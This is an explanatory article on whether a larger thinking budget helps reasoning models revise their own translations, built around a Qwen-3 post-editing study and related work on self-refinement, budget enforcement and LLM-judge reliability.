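# Self-correction by language models: does a larger thinking budget improve a model's revision of its own output?

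## What are self-correction and a thinking budget?

In research on language models, self-correction means that a model revises text it has written. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can take its own earlier output as input. For example, a user who dislikes a reply can paste it back and ask for a better one. Some papers use the term self-refinement instead of self-correction, and the usual term for revising a draft translation is post-editing.

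Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write working text before they answer. This text consists of thinking tokens, and the thinking budget is the largest number of them that the model may write in one call (a single request and its reply). "Thinking" is the field's name for this text, whether or not it resembles human thought.

A larger thinking budget might make a model better at revising its own work, since more working text leaves room to compare a draft with its source, look for faults and try alternatives. The benefit is uncertain, though, because the model has to find errors that it made itself, and a longer search can lead it to identify faults that do not exist.

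### Draft and revise

For example, a model might translate the German sentence *Sie hat ihm einen Korb gegeben* in two calls. In the first call, it receives the sentence and a request for an English translation. With a thinking budget of zero, it immediately replies, "She gave him a basket." In the second call, it receives the German sentence, the draft and a request to refine the draft, and it can write thinking tokens before it replies. It might use them to go through the phrase word by word and work out that *einen Korb geben* is an idiom for rejecting someone. It then replies, "She turned him down."

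*Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) uses this two-call procedure and is the most direct study of the question. (Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a model answers, rather than during training.) Six open Qwen-3 models of different sizes each translated with a zero budget, then revised their own drafts with budgets of 0, 500 and 1,000 thinking tokens. The revision prompt contains the source text, the draft, and instructions to act as a professional translator and give the refined translation without explanation. It does not indicate that the draft is the model's own work or that a good draft may stay as it is.

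That last omission could matter, because if the German sentence came from a story about a market stall, the basket might well be literal and the revision would spoil a correct translation. Where answers are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics, researchers can count how often revision turns a wrong answer into a right one (a fix) or a right answer into a wrong one (a flip). Revision raises the overall score only if fixes outnumber flips.

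### Other things that go by the same name

"Self-correction" also covers two processes other than calling a model again with its draft in context, and evidence about them does not necessarily apply to that kind of revision.

One form of self-correction is backtracking within a single span of thinking. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which its model, s1-32B, counts the letter r in "raspberry". The model goes through the word letter by letter, skips one of the two neighbouring r's and gets 2. It then recounts and gets 3, and only the 3 appears in the final answer. The model corrects its error without having finished a draft or received a second request.

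The other is revision guided by external feedback. For example, a programmer runs code that a model has written, a test fails, and the programmer includes the error message in the next prompt. The model now has evidence that the code is wrong, and often a hint about where. Researchers call revision without such feedback intrinsic self-correction.

The line between intrinsic self-correction and correction with outside feedback is not always sharp. Li and colleagues also tested a version of their revision prompt that includes a score out of 100 for the draft's quality. The score is the average of two ratings by another model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, which had a human translation to compare against for one of them. A low score doesn't show where the draft is wrong, but it is still outside information, so the plain prompt is the cleaner test of intrinsic self-correction. Backtracking and revision can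 also occur together. When a revising call has a thinking budget above zero, the model can propose an edit, drop it and propose another before its reply begins.

### How software enforces a budget

A reasoning model writes its working text between an opening marker and a closing marker, and then writes its answer. To limit the thinking, software has to make the closing marker appear within the thinking budget.

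At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next one. A small program called a logits processor can change the scores before that choice. The one Li and colleagues used counts tokens from the opening marker onwards. At about 95% of the budget, or around token 475 of 500, it begins to raise the scores of a line break and the closing marker, which makes an early finish more likely. If the span is still open at the limit, the processor forces a line break as the second-last token and the closing marker as the last. After that, it stops changing the scores and the model writes its answer in the normal way.

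A forced close can interrupt the model mid-argument or mid-sentence. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, the documentation for a similar tool, describes a default grace window of 10% of the budget, so a model with a budget of 500 tokens can use up to 550 to finish its sentence. Muennighoff and colleagues sometimes add "Final Answer:" after the closing marker to prompt the model for its best answer so far.

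They also introduced the opposite intervention. When the model is about to produce the closing marker, the software replaces it with "Wait" and the model continues. This caused the recount in the raspberry example, where the model would otherwise have stopped at 2. On 30 competition math problems, the intervention raised s1-32B's score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. However, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that repeated insertions can also make the model alternate between right and wrong answers.

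Studies differ in how often they insert "wait", which makes their results hard to compare. Li and colleagues insert it at most once, after at least five thinking tokens and only while some budget remains. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two versions that can insert it repeatedly. One inserts it every time the model is about to stop thinking. The other does so until the thinking reaches an exact number of tokens and then lets it end, so the chosen number is a minimum as well as a maximum.

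An ordinary thinking budget is only a maximum, and models can use far fewer tokens than it allows. The table gives the average number of thinking tokens that Li and colleagues recorded when models translated directly, with no draft to revise. DRT-7B is a model trained specially for literary translation.

| Model and material | Tokens used, cap of 1,000 | Tokens used, cap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, all datasets | 426 | 454 |
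| Qwen3-4B, all datasets | 737 | 822 |
| Qwen3-32B, all datasets | 700 | 748 |
| DRT-7B, single literary sentences | 477 | 477 |
| DRT-7B, whole literary documents | 966 | 1,870 |

Doubling the thinking budget increased Qwen3-32B's thinking by an average of 48 tokens. It did not increase DRT-7B's thinking on single sentences, though the same model used nearly its full budget on whole documents. Budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens may therefore produce almost equal amounts of thinking, in which case finding no difference in results would not show that additional thinking is useless. A mean of 700 tokens under a cap of 1,000 probably combines many short spans with some that the software cut off, which would explain why the mean rises slightly when the cap is raised.

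### What providers offer in late 2026

Exact budgets like these are easiest to set on open models, because the experimenter runs the software that picks the tokens. The large commercial providers have mostly moved to named levels, which influence the amount of thinking but don't set it exactly.

Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels for the effort setting: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high on most Claude models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the setting affects the visible reply and tool use as well as the thinking. The top models no longer accept numeric thinking budgets. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets one or tries to switch thinking off. On Claude Fable 5.2, the current model, thinking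 is always on, and the effort level controls its depth.

OpenAI has a similar scale for its reasoning models, with the levels none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model supports only some of these levels. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, does not support "none". Within a level, the models use more tokens on complex tasks than on simple ones.

Google switched from numeric thinking budgets to "thinking levels" in November 2025, when *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced them for Gemini 3 and its successors. Google's *Gemini thinking* currently lists low, medium and high for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with medium as the default. The newer Gemini 4 Carbon also takes a thinking level with each request, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026), an announcement by ngrok, a company that passes developers' requests on to AI models. The older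 Gemini 2.5 models take a number, up to 24,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes it as a soft limit that the model may not follow exactly. It adds that even when the number is set to zero, text that reads like reasoning can still appear in the answer.

All three companies also offer a hard limit on total output, which covers both the thinking and the reply. It is a poor substitute for a thinking budget, which ends the thinking but still lets the model answer. A request that hits the output limit stops immediately, so if the model is still thinking, the customer can pay for the tokens and receive no answer. OpenAI advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

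These changes make the two-call experiment harder to repeat on the strongest models. The experiment's baseline is a draft written without thinking, and neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra has a setting that guarantees one. Some smaller models still have such a setting. For example, users can disable thinking in Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below.

### Self-Refine and the argument it started

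Researchers had models revise their own text well before anyone could set a thinking budget. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the idea its best-known form, a loop in which one model plays three parts. It writes a draft, writes feedback on the draft, and rewrites the draft in the light of the feedback. In their notation, where *M* is the model, *x* the task, each *p* a prompt with worked examples and ‖ the joining of texts, the steps are:

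```
draft:     y_0     = M(p_gen ‖ x)
feedback:  fb_t    = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)
revision:  y_(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y_0 ‖ fb_0 ‖ ... ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)
```

The last line shows that the model receives all earlier drafts and comments each time it revises, which is meant to prevent repeated mistakes. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that the text is good enough, or after four rounds. The model gets no further training and no outside information. It is prompted to give feedback that identifies a specific phrase and how to fix it. For a slow program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, useful feedback identifies the loop and proposes the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2.

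Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single draft. GPT-4's success rate at speeding up programs rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and its score on writing a sentence that had to include up to 30 given concepts rose from 15 to 45. The largest gain was in dialogue, where the draft scored 25.4 and the revision 74.6. These scores are each text's share of the judges' preferences, so they show that the judges usually preferred the revision, but not by how much.

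The content of the feedback mattered. In a task that asks a model to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures by hand and attributed 94% of them to feedback that misidentified where the error was or suggested an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

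In the original paper, self-correction barely improved results in mathematics, unlike in the other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain grew to more than five points when an outside source could identify wrong answers, which suggests that the models could fix some of their errors if something else detected them.

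Later in 2023 other researchers disputed the broader promise of self-correction, reporting that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside help. The question reopened when reasoning models appeared. The models in the Self-Refine experiments had no thinking span, so they could check their work only in the written feedback. The two-call procedure of Li and colleagues has no separate feedback step, so the model can criticize the draft before rewriting it only in the thinking span. The budget limits how long that criticism can be.

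## Does a thinking budget improve a model's edit of its own translation?

Li and colleagues found that a thinking budget slightly improved most models' edits of their own translations. When scored against a human reference translation, five of six models' edits were better with up to 1,000 thinking tokens than with none. The gains ranged from less than a tenth of a point to two points on a 100-point scale, and a language model did all the scoring. The study first appeared in October 2025, and they published a revised version with the same post-editing results in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

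### The texts and the judge

The six Qwen-3 models range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model's name includes its size, so Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used each model's existing zero-budget translations for eight benchmarks as the drafts. The two years of biomedical abstracts share a row in the table.

| Benchmark | Material | Texts |
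|---|---|---|
| CAMT | Sentences with culture-specific expressions | 6,948 |
| MetaphorTrans | Literary sentences with similes and metaphors | 2,000 |
| RAGTrans | Sentences that call for outside documents | 1,999 |
| Commonsense-MT | Ambiguous sentences | 1,200 |
| WMT23 and WMT24 Biomedical | Abstracts of medical papers | 1,185 |
| LitEval-Corpus | Literary paragraphs | 187 |
| RTT | Sentences with compulsory terminology | 100 |
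| WMT24-Literary | Whole literary documents | 43 |

The texts cover eleven languages, with English or Chinese on one side of most pairs. Li and colleagues report one average per model and condition for the edits, with no breakdown by benchmark, so it is unclear whether thinking helped more with metaphors, say, than with medical abstracts.

The judge, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, scored each translation from 0 to 100. For the Gemini Reference-Based (GRB) score, it received the source text, the translation and a human translation for comparison. For the Gemini Reference-Free (GRF) score, it received only the source and the translation. The human translation could help with a draft like "She gave him a basket", because the judge could find the mistake by comparing the draft with "She turned him down" instead of having to recognize the German idiom.

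Li and colleagues adapted both prompts from earlier work. Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had GPT-4 score translations this way in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* and compared its scores with professional annotators' ratings. For pairs of translation systems, GPT-4's average scores ranked the same system higher as the annotators did 89.8% of the time with a human reference translation and 87.6% without one. COMET-22, a smaller model trained on human ratings, agreed with the annotators 83.9% of the time.

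Kocmi and Federmann's prompts described a score of 100 as "perfect meaning and grammar", but Li and colleagues changed this to ask for "faithfulness, expressiveness, and elegance" as well as preserved meaning. This may affect the results, because an edit can gain points by improving the style of a draft that was already correct.

### Edits with and without thinking

These are the average scores for the plain prompt, which doesn't tell the model how good its draft is.

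| Model | Score | Draft | Edit, budget 0 | Edit, budget 500 | Edit, budget 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GRB | 69.29 | 69.76 | 69.42 | 69.45 |
| | GRF | 67.48 | 67.76 | 67.94 | 67.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRB | 82.33 | 80.91 | 82.90 | 82.93 |
| | GRF | 81.73 | 79.16 | 81.99 | 82.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRB | 88.70 | 88.62 | 89.73 | 89.89 |
| | GRF | 88.59 | 88.63 | 89.94 | 90.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRB | 91.25 | 91.28 | 91.62 | 91.75 |
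| | GRF | 91.21 | 90.44 | 92.01 | 92.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | GRB | 92.20 | 92.24 | 92.48 | 92.53 |
| | GRF | 92.26 | 92.61 | 92.76 | 92.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | GRB | 92.20 | 92.42 | 92.50 | 92.50 |
| | GRF | 92.26 | 92.77 | 92.92 | 92.86 |

Comparing an edit with its draft shows whether the second call improved the translation, but a model might improve its draft simply by going over it again. The effect of the thinking budget is the difference between an edit at 1,000 tokens and an edit at zero, since both start from the same draft and the same prompt. Li and colleagues list only how each edit differs from the draft, so the budget's effect in the next table comes from subtracting one of those differences from the other. The change from editing without thinking and the change from adding the budget sum to the total change, apart from rounding.

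| Model | GRB: edit at 0 minus draft | GRB: edit at 1,000 minus edit at 0 | GRB: total | GRF: edit at 0 minus draft | GRF: edit at 1,000 minus edit at 0 | GRF: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.46 | −0.31 | +0.15 | +0.28 | +0.23 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.42 | +2.02 | +0.60 | −2.57 | +3.15 | +0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | +1.27 | +1.19 | +0.04 | +1.43 | +1.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.02 | +0.47 | +0.49 | −0.77 | +1.58 | +0.81 |
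| Qwen3-14B | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.33 | +0.35 | +0.24 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.30 | +0.51 | +0.10 | +0.61 |

The thinking budget helped Qwen3-1.7B the most, but mostly by keeping its edits from making the translation worse. Editing without thinking lowered the draft's GRB score by 1.42 points, while editing with thinking raised it by 0.60. Avoiding damage therefore accounted for about 70% of the 2.02-point benefit on GRB, and for more than 80% of the benefit on GRF.

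Qwen3-4B is a better example of thinking that improves a translation. Its edits with no thinking budget barely changed the average score, so nearly all of the budget's benefit was a gain over the draft. For Qwen3-8B, editing without thinking did not lower the GRB score but lowered the GRF score by 0.77 points. Avoiding that drop accounts for about half of the budget's benefit on GRF and none of it on GRB.

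Edits made with thinking have a higher average score than their drafts in all 48 comparisons, which cover both prompts, both scores and both nonzero budgets. Without thinking, the edits score higher in only 15 of 24. These comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same drafts and the same judge, but random variation alone would be unlikely to produce such a pattern.

The experiment does not test the model translating the text from scratch with the same thinking budget. It can therefore show that thinking improves an edit, but not that the model needed a draft to benefit from thinking.

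### From 500 to 1,000 tokens

Almost all of the benefit came from the first 500 tokens. Averaged over the six models, raising the budget from zero to 500 added 0.57 points on GRB and 1.03 on GRF. Raising it from 500 to 1,000 added 0.06 and 0.09. Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower at 1,000 than at 500 on both.

The larger budget may have produced little extra thinking, since these models stopped well short of a 1,000-token cap on average when they translated directly. Li and colleagues do not report how much the models thought while editing, so we cannot tell from their results whether the models gained nothing from thinking beyond 500 tokens or did little such thinking.

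### The smallest and largest models

Qwen3-0.6B shows no clear trend. On GRB, it edited best without thinking, and a budget of 1,000 lowered the score by 0.31 points. On GRF, the same budget raised it by 0.23. When the prompt includes a quality score, thinking instead adds 0.30 points on GRB. A likely reason for the mixed results is that the model lacks the knowledge to recognize its errors, in which case more thinking would give it more room to guess. A shortage of errors cannot be the reason, because the drafts average 69 points and leave plenty to correct.

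Qwen3-32B improved its drafts by 0.22 points on GRB and 0.51 on GRF without any thinking, and a thinking budget added only about 0.1 to either score. Li and colleagues suggest that the model performs near its peak without extended thinking.

The judge may also have had trouble telling good translations apart. The drafts of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have practically the same average on both scores, although one model is more than twice the size of the other. In Kocmi and Federmann's data, GPT-4 gave a score of 95 to 53% of translations when it had a reference and to 61% when it didn't, and it hardly ever gave a score between 95 and 100. If Gemini-2.0-Flash scores similarly, a slight improvement to a good translation will often leave its score unchanged. This could partly explain why the measured benefit is small for the largest models.

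The largest model also differs from the rest less sharply than it appears to on GRB. On GRF, Qwen3-14B made more than half of its total gain without thinking. The results fit a gradual trend, in which larger models need less thinking to make a useful edit, at least as well as they fit an exception at 32 billion parameters.

### Telling the model how good its draft is

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the prompt that includes a quality score. The instruction is to refine the draft based on the source text "and its quality evaluation", and the prompt ends with a line such as "Quality Score: 85/100". The number is the average of the draft's GRB and GRF scores.

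The GRB half is outside information that nobody translating a new text would have, because a user who had a human translation would not need a machine translation.

Gemini-2.0-Flash also grades the finished edit, which creates a risk that *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls metric interference. When a metric influences a translation and then scores it, the score can rise without any improvement that people would recognize. In one of the paper's tests, a translation model produced 20 candidates for each Chinese text, and the researchers used an LLM judge, Prometheus 2, to choose among them. The average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the average score from COMET-22, which was not used to choose, fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

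The influence is much weaker in the editing experiment, where the judge supplies a single quality score and does not choose between versions. If it had inflated the results, edits made with the score should have done better than edits made without it. At a budget of 1,000, they did worse for five of the six models on GRB and for three of the six on GRF. Only Qwen3-1.7B seemed to benefit noticeably, by 0.35 and 0.43 points.

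Li and colleagues conclude that the two prompts perform almost equally once the model has a thinking budget, and their numbers support this. At zero budget, edits with the quality score have the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, which contradicts the paper's statement that the quality score generally does worse there. The largest differences at zero budget are a gain of 1.10 GRF points for Qwen3-1.7B and a loss of 0.94 for Qwen3-8B.

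The quality score might be of little use because it doesn't identify the error and, if most drafts score around 95, it rarely distinguishes one draft from another. LLM judges are also less reliable on single texts than on averages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic evaluators with human ratings in 16 language pairs. The LLM judges were best at ranking whole translation systems, but simpler metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better on individual passages. The quality-score prompt relies on judgments of individual passages. In another part of the shared task, the organizers gave correction systems both a quality score and the location of suspected errors, and the systems still found it hard to improve a translation with only small changes.

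### How much is half a point?

Editing with a thinking budget of 1,000 and the plain prompt raised the drafts' scores by an average of 0.51 points on GRB and 0.76 on GRF. These gains can be compared with the effect of using a larger model. Qwen3-8B's drafts scored 2.56 GRB points above Qwen3-4B's, and Qwen3-4B closed nearly half of that gap by editing with thinking. Qwen3-8B closed about half of its 0.95-point gap to Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-1.7B, which was 6.37 points behind the next larger model, closed less than a tenth of its gap. By this measure, the gains are modest but worthwhile for models in the middle of the size range.

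The average gain does not show what a reader would notice. If the judge mostly gives scores in steps of five, as GPT-4 did, a gain of half a point could mean that one translation in ten went up by five points, or that one in a hundred went up by 50 because the edit fixed a translation that was badly wrong. The second result would matter far more to someone relying on the text. The averages also do not show how many drafts got worse. Li and colleagues do not count fixes and flips, which are harder to define for translations than for answers in mathematics.

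For older metrics, *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) used human ratings of thousands of pairs of translation systems to work out how often people agree with a metric at each size of difference. For 80% agreement, two systems had to differ by 2.34 points on BLEU, which counts overlapping words, but by only 0.56 on COMET-22. A half-point gain can therefore be fairly convincing on COMET-22 but almost meaningless on BLEU. The study left out LLM judges, so it provides no threshold for GRB or GRF. Its results also mean that GPT-4's agreement rate of nearly 90% does not carry over to differences of a few tenths of a point, because that rate includes many pairs of systems that were much further apart.

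Kocmi and colleagues found that some metrics were much more accurate when comparing a system with an improved version of itself than when comparing unrelated systems. A two-point gain on BLEU matched human opinion about 90% of the time in related pairs and about 55% in unrelated ones. A draft and an edit by the same model are closely related, so a small score difference between them may be more trustworthy than the same difference between two unrelated models.

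### Could the differences be chance?

Li and colleagues write that thinking pushes the mid-sized models "significantly above" the baseline, but report no significance test or error bars. Kocmi and colleagues consider such tests especially important when differences are small.

A rough calculation suggests which gains from the budget might be statistically significant. If the change from one edit to another varies between texts with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, an average over all 13,662 texts would have a standard error of about 0.09. Differences of less than twice that could easily be chance. The gains for Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B would be well above this threshold. Qwen3-14B's gain of 0.29 GRB points would also exceed it, but Qwen3-32B's 0.08 would not.

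The calculation gives every text equal weight, but the published figures leave some doubt about whether that is right. Li and colleagues describe the drafts as the zero-budget translations from their earlier experiments, but the averages don't match. Qwen3-0.6B's average GRB score is 58.2 in the earlier results and 69.3 for the drafts, while Qwen3-32B's is 90.9 and 92.2. They do not explain the difference. Perhaps the earlier averages give each test set equal weight, so that 43 literary documents count as much as 6,948 short sentences, while the editing averages give each text equal weight. Small models probably struggle most with long literary texts, which would explain why the mismatch shrinks as the models grow. If the editing averages did weight the test sets equally, the standard error in the example would rise to about 0.20, and Qwen3-14B's gain would no longer be clearly distinguishable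 from zero.

Variation in the judge's scores is another source of error, and it can be measured. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a study of machine translation for classical texts, had its judge score the same items repeatedly and checked that the resulting variation was smaller than the smallest effect it reported. Li and colleagues do not report such a check. However, averaging over thousands of texts largely cancels out random errors, though not a consistent preference for one kind of text.

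### What the judge might prefer

If Gemini-2.0-Flash gives higher scores to a certain style and thinking moves edits toward that style, scores will rise no matter how many texts the experiment includes. This is more plausible because the scoring prompt mentions elegance. It is also more plausible because Lavie and colleagues found that some automatic evaluators gave good scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source. Their shared task included texts designed to expose evaluators' weaknesses.

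The agreement between GRB and GRF is only limited reassurance, since both scores come from the same model. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested a later Gemini judge with and without a human reference and found that the reference barely changed the judge's agreement with human raters. The two scores are therefore closer to a repeated measurement than to two independent ones.

Li and colleagues report only the Gemini scores for edits, and a different kind of metric would have been more informative. They also scored direct translations with COMET-22 and its reference-free relative COMETKiwi. When the budget for direct translation went from zero to 1,000, the larger models (Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B) rose on both Gemini scores but fell slightly on both COMET metrics. Qwen3-14B fell about 0.6 points out of 100 on COMET-22, and people agree with that metric about 80% of the time when scores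 differ by that much. The edits might show the same split, in which case whether the larger models improved would depend on which metric one trusts.

Human raters could settle this, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study has none. They consider human judgment most valuable for the literary and cultural texts, where tone and style matter and which make up about two-thirds of the material. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) was designed more cautiously. It used one metric to select translations, five others to grade them, and human raters to check the results for English to Japanese. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used LLM scores based on Kocmi and Federmann's GEMBA method to find serious errors in translations from Pali. The scores were the best signal it tested, but their quality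 depended on which model did the scoring, and the study concluded that human review was still necessary.

In this experiment, a Google model graded only the output of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the tendency of LLM judges to favor text from their own model family is not a concern.

### One family of models

The paper covers twelve models, but its editing experiment used only the six from Qwen-3. These six probably share much of their training data and methods, so they are closer to one case at six sizes than to six separate cases. A family with different training might edit more cautiously without a thinking budget, and thinking would then prevent less damage.

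All six models are also small by the standards of late 2026. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, the benefit of the budget on GRB shrinks with each increase in model size, from 2.02 points to 1.27, 0.47, 0.29 and 0.08. This trend could mean that a much larger model would gain nothing from thinking before it edits. It could equally mean that the larger models' drafts were too good for Gemini-2.0-Flash to grade finely, or that the benchmarks were too easy for them. A test of the strongest current models would need harder texts and a judge that can make finer distinctions.

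## Does the gain come from revising or from thinking?

As far as the published figures show, the gain comes mostly from thinking. In the translation study, the Qwen-3 models gained about as much from thinking before translating a text from scratch as from thinking before editing a draft. Li and colleagues nevertheless say thinking has "limited and inconsistent benefits" for direct translation and is "highly effective" for editing.

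### What a zero-budget baseline can show

When a model writes a draft with no thinking budget and then edits it with thinking, the edit could score higher because the model had a draft to look at or because it had room to think. In the example of *einen Korb geben*, the model corrected its literal draft once it had thinking tokens. If it had been given the same tokens in the first call, it might have written "She turned him down" without needing a draft to revise.

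A similar problem affected one of the Self-Refine experiments. The model had to write text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompt for the draft did not clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback step checked for missing ones. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5. With the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt told the model to include all the concepts, the draft alone covered 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%. The original gain came from an instruction that the first prompt had left out, much as the translation study had left thinking out of the first call.

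In a critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a test of self-correction fair only if it starts from the "best-possible" first response. They mean a response written with best effort, using all the information available to the revision step. They had search engines, code interpreters and extra training in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a thinking budget. A model that can think has not done its best when it writes a draft without thinking, so improving that draft does not show that it can improve its best work.

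The zero-budget baseline is still useful in practice. A translation app might show an instant draft and replace it with a better version a few seconds later, and its users benefit whatever causes the improvement. But a developer choosing between a quick draft followed by a careful edit and a single careful translation needs to compare those two directly.

### Four baselines

Researchers can compare an edit made with thinking against four baselines, and each answers a different question.

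| Baseline | How the edit differs from it | What a better edit would show |
|---|---|---|
| The unedited zero-budget draft | The model sees a draft and thinks | The whole procedure improves the draft |
| An edit of the same draft at zero budget | The model thinks | Thinking helps the model edit |
| A fresh attempt with the same thinking budget | The model sees a draft | A draft helps a model that is already thinking |
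| Any method with the same total tokens | The model spends its tokens on revision | Revision is a good use of those tokens |

Li and colleagues report results for the unedited draft and for the edit made with a thinking budget of zero. They also had the models translate from scratch with a thinking budget, but do not compare those translations with the edits.

Comparing the zero-budget edit with the draft also shows what another pass achieves without thinking. In *Please Translate Again*, Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash translate English texts into eight languages, then asked for another, better translation. The second version generally scored higher on COMET metrics, especially for longer texts, while third and fourth versions added little. They recommend this request as a minimum baseline for studies of reasoning in translation. The Qwen-3 models' zero-budget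 edits, by contrast, were slightly worse than their drafts on average.

Revised answers need to be compared with fresh attempts because a model's second answer can differ from its first by chance. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for five models. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between revised and new answers for four of the models, and revision did slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on these questions rose from 94.8% to 95.3% after revision, which might look like a small success if compared only with its first answers. When the task was to guess the rating that accompanied a film review, revision did significantly worse than a new answer for all five models.

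*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of seeing a draft. Reasoning models solved problems either from scratch or with a wrong solution in view, and they could think in both cases. Seeing the wrong solution typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers deliberately chose wrong drafts for fairly hard problems, so the result shows how much a bad draft can hurt rather than the effect of an average draft.

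Being told to try again can also change the result. As a control for this, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models that correct themselves with generated hints, replaced the hint with a bare statement that the previous answer was wrong and a request for a new one. The gains were small and inconsistent, and some probably arose because ruling out one option makes a multiple-choice question easier.

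The equal-token baseline is the strictest, because revision's token count includes the draft as well as the edit. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that no method it tested significantly beat repeated sampling at an equal number of generated tokens.

### The missing comparison

The direct-translation results allow a rough comparison between revising a draft and making a fresh attempt. Li and colleagues had the same six models translate the same benchmarks with thinking budgets of 0 to 2,000 tokens. In the table, "direct" is the change in score when the budget for translating from scratch rises from 0 to 1,000 tokens. "Edit" is the total change in score from the draft to an edit made with a budget of 1,000 tokens and the plain prompt. Gemini again gave the scores, with a human reference (GRB) and without one (GRF).

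| Model | GRB, direct | GRB, edit | GRF, direct | GRF, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.79 | +0.15 | +0.03 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.26 | +0.60 | +1.82 | +0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.47 | +1.19 | +1.57 | +1.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.34 | +0.49 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.35 | +0.33 | +0.41 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.61 | +0.30 | +0.71 | +0.61 |
| Average | +0.54 | +0.51 | +0.89 | +0.76 |

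Editing produced gains similar in size to those from thinking before a direct translation. The gain from thinking was larger in seven of the twelve pairs and slightly larger on average on both scores. Only Qwen3-0.6B clearly gained more from editing on both scores.

The gains level off for both direct translation and edits, if anything sooner for edits. For direct translation, the six Qwen-3 models' average GRB gain over a zero budget was about zero at 100 tokens, 0.36 at 500, 0.54 at 1,000 and 0.64 at 2,000. Their average GRF gain was 0.15 at 100 tokens and 0.70 at 500, and it stopped growing after 1,000. Li and colleagues, however, write that direct translation improves slightly with the first 100 or so tokens and then plateaus. Edits barely improved after 500 tokens on either score.

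### Two different averages

This comparison is weaker because the study's two sets of averages don't match. Qwen3-4B's zero-budget translations, for example, have a GRB score of 84.9 in the direct-translation results but 88.7 as drafts for editing, so a one-point gain may not mean the same thing in both sets.

Another set of figures in the paper may avoid this problem. To test the effect of inserting "wait", Li and colleagues list scores for ordinary direct translation at a budget of 1,000 alongside the scores after the insertion. The ordinary scores seem to use the same average as the editing results. For example, Qwen3-0.6B has a GRB score of 68.9 in this set, close to the 69.3 of its drafts, but 57.4 in the main direct-translation results at the same budget. This is only an inference, but if it is right, all four combinations of draft and thinking can be put on one scale, averaged here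 over the six models.

| Task and score | Budget 0 | Budget 1,000 | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch, GRB | 85.99 | 86.52 | +0.53 |
| Editing a draft, GRB | 85.87 | 86.51 | +0.64 |
| Translating from scratch, GRF | 85.59 | 86.19 | +0.60 |
| Editing a draft, GRF | 85.23 | 86.35 | +1.12 |

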